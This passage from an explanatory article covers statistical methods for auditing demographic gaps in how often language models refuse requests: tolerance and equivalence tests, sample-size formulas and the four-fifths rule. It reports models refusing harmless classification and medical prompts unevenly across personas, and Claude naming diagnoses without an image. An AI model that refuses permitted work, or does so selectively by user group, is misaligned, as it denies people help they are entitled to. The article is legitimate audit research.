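Vohra then changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" for the 65-year-old white man, and Claude refused all 100 times. Vohra did not rerun the other 12 versions, so V for the new wording is unknown, but the group that had produced the original value no longer stood out. Claude's behaviour depended on the combination of the word "mole" and the description, since the word was in every group's prompt and can't explain the disparity by itself.

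An ordinary check for sensitivity to wording could have missed this, because three paraphrases of the question for that group changed Claude's answers very little, while replacing one noun removed the effect. The noun made little difference to GPT-5.4, which most often diagnosed a 65-year-old brown woman with a harmless skin growth, in 62 percent of responses for a "mole" and 65 percent for a "lesion". An auditor can tell these cases apart by testing every group with several wordings, including different key nouns, and reporting the gap between groups for each wording.

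Two of the earlier problems also affect this result. In 62 of its 94 diagnoses, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Software that checked only the explanations would have labelled those responses as refusals. The description also carries medical information, since melanoma is more common among older white men. Vohra notes that the experiment can't distinguish a stereotype from knowledge of disease rates, although neither justifies a diagnosis without an image.

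*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) varied several factors at once to compare the influence of wording with that of the others. It gave 16 models three harmless classification tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive a text is. Each task had 15 personas and nine phrasings. The study drew these at random for each text because testing every combination would have been too expensive.

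The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0 percent for one Qwen model to 87 percent for a version of Llama 2. The average rate across models was 1.4 percent for the logic task and 14.7 percent for the offensiveness task. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate ranged from 4.2 percent for an able-bodied persona to 14.7 percent for a Black persona. Every phrasing had a statistically significant effect, but with about two million responses, even weak effects are significant.

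This ranking depends on what the researchers included. If some models almost never refuse and others refuse most of the time, the choice of model will look very important, but differences between personas can still be large in the models that do refuse. Averages can also hide the influence of phrasing. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 refused 55 percent of prompts when it was free to explain its answer and about 8 percent when it had to answer with only a label.

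The choice of comparison group also affects the conclusion. A Black persona was refused far more often than a persona described only as a man, which was refused 4.3 percent of the time. Most of that difference may come from mentioning race at all rather than from bias against Black users, because a White persona was refused 12.3 percent of the time. Mentioning race can't be the whole explanation, though, because an Asian persona was not among the five most refused. Comparing Black and White personas isolates the effect of being Black better than comparing a Black persona with one whose race is unstated.

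The software in this audit labeled any response beginning with "no," as a refusal, but some prompts asked whether a given persona would classify a text in a certain way, and "no" is a reasonable start to an answer. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not check the labels by hand. They assume that any missed refusals are spread evenly enough not to change the results, but a persona that changes how often a model says "no" would also change its measured refusal rate.

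An audit of one model reveals little about others. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models answered a survey about abortion stigma while playing 627 personas. Only a small version of Llama 3.1 refused at all, so an audit without it would have found no disparity in refusals. That model refused on 8 to 10 percent of personas in each run. Its refusal rate was 75 percent for personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1 percent for White personas, and Cramér's V for race was 0.42.

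Race may not be the cause even there. Some refusals included the claim that the request involved a minor, and the model refused most often when a persona combined several traits, such as being young, religious and non-White. If the personas in the "Other" category were younger on average, age could account for part of the gap. Comparing personas of the same age, or changing only the race of each persona, would show how much of the gap remains.

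## How large a disparity has to be to matter

Even when demographic group causes a gap in refusal rates, the gap may be too small to matter. A chi-square test can't determine whether it matters, because it only tests whether the gap differs from zero. An auditor can instead choose a tolerance (the largest acceptable disparity) before seeing the data, and then test whether the gap exceeds it.

### The tolerance test and the equivalence test

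Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. In a tolerance test, the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at most 5 points, so rejecting it means that the gap is too large. The auditor decides in advance which group might be worse off, subtracts the other group's refusal rate from that group's, and calculates

z = (observed gap − tolerance) / standard error of the gap

A large positive z is evidence of a violation.

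An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the gap is at least 5 points in either direction. To reject it, the auditor needs two one-sided tests to show that the gap is below 5 points and above −5. Rejection is evidence that the gap is acceptably small. Drug regulators use the same logic when they require a generic drug to deliver nearly the same dose as the original.

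A tolerance test with too few prompts favors the developer because it rarely finds a violation. Under an equivalence test, the developer has a reason to use more prompts, because too few can't certify that the disparity is small enough. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, recommend the tolerance test for outside auditors, who want to show that a model is unfair. They suggest that a company auditing its own model might prefer to swap the hypotheses.

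A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap gives the result of both tests. If the whole interval is above 5 points, the model violates the tolerance. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, the gap is acceptable. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Under this rule, each one-sided test has a false-positive rate of at most about 2.5 percent.

| Refusal rates | Prompts per group | p-value for no difference | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Result with a 5-point tolerance |
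|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 50% | 100,000 | <0.00001 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Acceptable |
| 60% and 50% | 5,000 | <0.00001 | 8.1 to 11.9 | Violation |
| 60% and 50% | 100 | 0.16 | −3.7 to 23.7 | Inconclusive |
| 57% and 50% | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.6 to 11.4 | Inconclusive |

The first two audits have equally small p-values but opposite results. The third found the same rates as the second, but with 100 prompts per group, the true gap could be zero, 5 points or 20. In the last row, the difference is significant and the observed gap is above the tolerance, yet a true gap of 3 or 4 points would fit the data well.

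Haq and Saldías's audit of Gemma 3 found an 8.3-point gap between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White, which meets the stricter test. Assuming the prompts are independent, the interval for the gap is 6.7 to 9.9 points even with the largest possible number of discordant pairs. The gap therefore exceeds a 5-point tolerance but not a 10-point one.

### No refusals in 30 prompts

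Auditors often treat a nonsignificant difference, or no observed difference, as proof of equal treatment. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for career advice. They used 30 prompts and eight user identities, such as "a younger male immigrant professional", and concluded that access was uniform because neither model refused any request.

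Thirty prompts without a refusal are compatible with a refusal rate of almost 10 percent, because a model that refuses 9.5 percent of such prompts would answer 30 in a row about one time in 20. For two identities with no refusals in 30 prompts each, Newcombe's method gives a 95 percent interval for the gap from about −11 to 11 points. An equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance would therefore be inconclusive. Bringing the interval inside 5 points would take 73 prompts per identity without a refusal, and bringing it inside 1 point would take 381.

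The conclusion may well be right, since current models seldom refuse ordinary career questions, but that reason comes from outside the audit. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues acknowledge limited power to detect small effects, and they were mainly interested in the tone of the answers rather than refusals.

GPT-4o's nonsignificant result for gender in Khorramrouz and Levy's audit has the same problem to a lesser degree. The refusal rate for one gender could still have differed from the others by up to about 7 percentage points, so an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would not show that the rates were equivalent.

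### Choosing the number of prompts

An auditor who has set a tolerance can work out how many prompts the test needs. Singh and colleagues give a formula, which for two groups of equal size becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (assumed gap − tolerance)²

where n is the number of prompts per group and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. The auditor has to assume a true gap, and the denominator depends on how far that gap is from the tolerance rather than from zero.

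For an equivalence test, the distance is from the assumed gap to the nearest edge of the tolerance. If the assumed gap is zero, 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the test can fail if the estimate falls too close to either edge.

| Assumed refusal rates | What the auditor wants to show | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | Gap above zero | 385 |
| 60% and 50% | Gap above 5 points | 1,540 |
| 57% and 50% | Gap above 5 points | 9,700 |
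| 56% and 50% | Gap above 5 points | 39,000 |
| 50% and 50% | Gap within 5 points | 2,100 |
| 52% and 50% | Gap within 5 points | 4,400 |

Proving that a gap exceeds the tolerance takes many prompts when the gap is only slightly larger, and an auditor may reasonably decide that a 6-point gap isn't worth 78,000 prompts. Certifying equal treatment also requires a minimum sample. Near a refusal rate of 50 percent, an audit needs at least about 770 independent prompts per group to certify a 5-point tolerance. With fewer, the confidence interval for the gap extends beyond 5 points even if the observed rates are identical.

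Singh and colleagues show that a test needs the fewest prompts when they are split in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's refusal rate. If a pilot study suggests refusal rates of 50 and 5 percent, the first group should get about 70 percent of the prompts, which reduces the total by 13 percent compared with an equal split. For rates of 60 and 50 percent, an equal split is practically optimal.

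Matched prompts can reduce the required sample much more. In the earlier example with 800 templates, the matched interval of 1.0 to 4.0 points is within the tolerance, while the interval that ignores matching, −1.6 to 6.6, is inconclusive. If two groups get different outcomes on only 5 percent of templates and there is no true gap, a 5-point equivalence test needs about 210 templates instead of 2,100, though that figure is rough because it rests on only about 10 discordant pairs. When each group has its own prompts, repeated responses increase the required sample, and the auditor should multiply n by the design effect.

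### Certifying a violation or screening for one

Whether a false alarm or a missed violation is worse depends on what happens after the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two purposes. Violation certification supports a formal finding that may lead to a fine or a product's withdrawal, so the priority is to avoid reporting a violation when the disparity is acceptable. Missing a violation is the greater concern in sensitivity screening, which gives early warning that a model needs a closer look.

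Their certification test calculates the p-value as if the gap were exactly at the tolerance, because that is the acceptable gap most likely to cause a false accusation. With a 5 percent significance level, the test wrongly certifies a violation in about 5 percent of large audits if the gap equals the tolerance. For any smaller gap, the error rate falls toward zero as the audit grows. The test also gives a lower confidence bound on the gap, from which readers can see how large a tolerance the model would violate.

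Tang and colleagues' screening tests are more sensitive than certification but raise more false alarms. In one simulation, they divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, set a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, certification flagged at least one group in 5 percent of audits, and the more sensitive of the two screening tests did so in 90 percent. When half the groups were at 0.50, twice the tolerance, certification found 19 percent of them and screening found 58 percent. On average, 4 percent of the groups that certification flagged were false alarms, compared with 16 percent for screening.

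The distinction is useful, but an auditor can screen more simply. In large samples, the more sensitive screening test flags a group if a one-sided tolerance test is significant at the 8 percent level. It also flags 5 percent of groups at random, because it compares two halves of the same group's data, which gives no information about the gap. In total, it has a 12.6 percent chance of flagging a group whose gap equals the tolerance. By Tang and colleagues' formulas, raising the certification test's significance level to 12.6 percent would work better. The test would then detect a gap two standard errors above the tolerance 80 percent of the time instead of 74, and would almost never flag a group well within the tolerance.

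COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Among defendants it rated as higher-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than white ones. The lower bound for this gap was 2.5 percentage points at 90 percent confidence, which is enough to show that the gap exceeds a 1-point tolerance but not a 3-point one.

That bound treats the white defendants' rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate from the same data. ProPublica, the news organization that compiled the data, reported that 1,369 of 2,174 higher-risk Black defendants and 505 of 854 higher-risk white defendants reoffended. Including the uncertainty in both rates lowers the bound to 1.3 points. At 95 percent confidence it is 0.6, so the tool no longer violates even the 1-point tolerance. A refusal audit also needs the standard error of the difference, even if one group serves as the reference.

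### Who sets the tolerance

Statistics can't determine how large a disparity is tolerable. Tang and colleagues say it depends on the legal, ethical or practical context. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring the disparity in whatever the model replaces, such as medical care, and tolerating no more than that. For a chatbot, the comparison might be the previous version or a human helpdesk. This is a practical starting point, but it means accepting existing discrimination.

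Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that hand-picked thresholds are arbitrary and apply the same standard to a group of 10 people as to a group of 10,000. They propose calling a disparity a violation whenever it differs significantly from zero, so smaller groups need a larger gap.

Comparing an observed gap with a threshold ignores sampling error, but a tolerance test accounts for it and keeps the threshold. A significance rule also has a threshold, which depends on the sample size. Near a refusal rate of 50 percent, a gap has to reach 14 points to be significant with 100 prompts per group, but only 0.4 points with 100,000. Since the auditor's budget determines the sample size in a refusal audit, under a significance rule it also determines how large a gap is tolerated.

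Whether a tolerance is set as a difference or a ratio matters as much as its size. A 5-point tolerance allows refusal rates of 50 and 55 percent, which few users would notice, but it also allows rates of 1 and 6 percent, where one group is refused six times as often. A ratio can be too strict when refusals are rare and too lenient when they are common. A rule that no group's refusal rate may be more than 1.25 times another's forbids rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent but allows 60 and 75 percent. For an auditor who cares about the number of people turned away, a difference is better, with a smaller tolerance when refusals are rare. If the concern is how unequally refusals fall on the groups, a ratio is better, provided there are enough refusals to estimate it.

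### The four-fifths rule

People working in US employment law have argued over these questions since the 1970s. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. For example, hiring 30 percent of female applicants and 50 percent of male applicants gives a ratio of 0.6, which fails the rule.

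Courts developed a different test, based on statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court compared the number of Mexican Americans called for grand jury service in a Texas county with the number expected from their share of the population. The county had called 339 when the expected number was 688, a difference of about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would cast doubt on whether the selection was random. Two standard deviations is roughly the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

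The two tests can disagree, just as effect sizes and p-values can. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule, although chance could easily explain it. If an employer hires 50 percent of 50,000 men and 49 percent of 50,000 women, the ratio of 0.98 passes, but the difference is more than three standard deviations. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

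On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). The Justice Department argues that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pressured them to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

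The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but that the commission had not yet issued one. Mondaq, a legal news site, noted after the June opinion that the Guidelines were still in the federal code.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the Guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991. The standard-deviation tests don't depend on the Guidelines either, since they come from court decisions. Auditors of algorithms often borrow the four-fifths rule, though neither it nor the standard-deviation tests ever governed how a chatbot treats its users.

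Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule concerns their ratio. Selection rates of 30 and 15 percent differ by 15 points, which is within a 20-point limit, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

An auditor also has to decide which outcome counts as being selected. The natural choice for harmless requests is getting an answer, but this makes the rule very lenient when refusals are uncommon:

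| Refusal rates | Answer rates | Ratio of answer rates | Four-fifths rule | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 90% and 80% | 0.89 | Pass | 2.0 |
| 1% and 20% | 99% and 80% | 0.81 | Pass | 20.0 |
| 20.7% and 28.9% (Gemma 3) | 79.3% and 71.1% | 0.90 | Pass | 1.4 |
| 35.4% and 50.8% (Qwen2-VL) | 64.6% and 49.2% | 0.76 | Fail | 1.4 |

A model can refuse one group 20 times as often as another and still pass. If it answers every request from the best-served group, it can refuse a fifth of the requests from any other group. Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL have almost the same ratio of refusal rates, but Gemma 3 passes and Qwen2-VL fails because Qwen2-VL refuses more requests overall.

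### The case against tolerating any gap

Even a small gap in refusal rates can produce many extra refusals when a model has many users. Ferrara and colleagues warn that evaluators who use thresholds can unjustly overlook minor disparities in large groups. If a group's members send a chatbot 10 million harmless requests a week, a 1-point gap means 100,000 extra refusals, even though the gap is well within a 5-point tolerance.

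This is a good argument for a smaller tolerance, and an auditor can use it to choose one. If 10,000 extra refusals a week is the most anyone could defend, the tolerance for that group is 0.1 points. The argument doesn't support a tolerance of zero, because no finite audit can show that a gap is exactly zero, so a developer could never pass. Even a tolerance of 0.1 points is hard to enforce, because certifying that a gap is within it would take about 5 million independent prompts per group when refusal rates are near 50 percent. It would take far fewer if refusals are rare or the prompts are matched.

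An average can also hide a large gap in one area. A model might treat two groups alike on 95 percent of prompts but refuse one group 20 percentage points more often on the remaining 5 percent, which concern housing. The overall gap would be 1 percentage point, which an audit might accept despite the disparity on housing. The auditor can set a separate tolerance for each important topic, but then needs enough prompts on each.

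Another objection is that any threshold permits discrimination below it. A developer who knows that the limit is 5 percentage points has no reason to reduce a gap of 4, and might even introduce one. If a developer instructed a model to be more suspicious of Muslim users, most people would object even if the refusal rates differed by only half a point.

The usual reply is that a tolerance determines what the statistics alone can establish, and other evidence still counts. Disparate-impact law works similarly. As the law firm Hinckley Allen explains, showing a disparity is only the first step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate effect. By the same reasoning, a developer with an easy fix for a 4-point gap in refusal rates should make it, and an instruction singling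 out a religion is wrong regardless of the size of the measured gap.

The reply works only if people treat the tolerance that way, and people tend to aim for a published pass mark. A developer could also meet it by refusing the better-served group more often, which would close the gap without helping anyone. Publishing the interval and the refusal rates along with the verdict makes both kinds of gaming easier to spot.

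### Requiring a small p-value and a minimum V

Instead of testing against a tolerance, some organizations combine a significance test to filter out noise with a minimum effect size to filter out trivial differences. The LinkedIn system that Hosseini describes, for example, uses a minimum V of 0.01.

In one of Hosseini's examples, V was 0.013 but the p-value was 0.995, so the system correctly raised no flag. (The reported chi-square of 0.21 gives that V only with about 1,200 users or fewer, while the experiment had several million, so one of these figures is probably wrong.)

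The combined rule doesn't test whether the true disparity exceeds the minimum. The p-value concerns a gap of zero, and the observed effect size includes noise. Consider a rule that flags a model if p is below 0.05 and the observed gap is more than 5 points, with 1,000 prompts per group and refusal rates near 50 percent:

| True gap | Flagged by the combined rule | Flagged by the tolerance test |
|---|---|---|
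| 4 points | 33% | 1% |
| 5 points | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 99% | 62% |

The combined rule, which requires both a significant result and an observed gap above 5 points, is sensitive enough for screening but too weak to support an accusation. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the observed gap will exceed 5 about half the time, however many prompts are used. With 100 prompts per group, the minimum gap has no effect because only gaps of about 14 points or more are significant.

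Setting the minimum in terms of V adds another problem, because V is small when refusals are rare or when only one of many groups differs. With a minimum of 0.1, the rule would never flag refusal rates of 1 and 3 percent in a large audit. At an overall refusal rate of 50 percent, one nationality among 21 could differ from all the others by 23 points without being flagged.

LinkedIn's rule suits its purpose because a flag only prompts an investigation and Hosseini set the minimum very low. An auditor of refusals could use a similar rule to choose which pairs of groups to investigate further, then send new prompts for those pairs and test the gap in refusal rates against a tolerance in percentage points.
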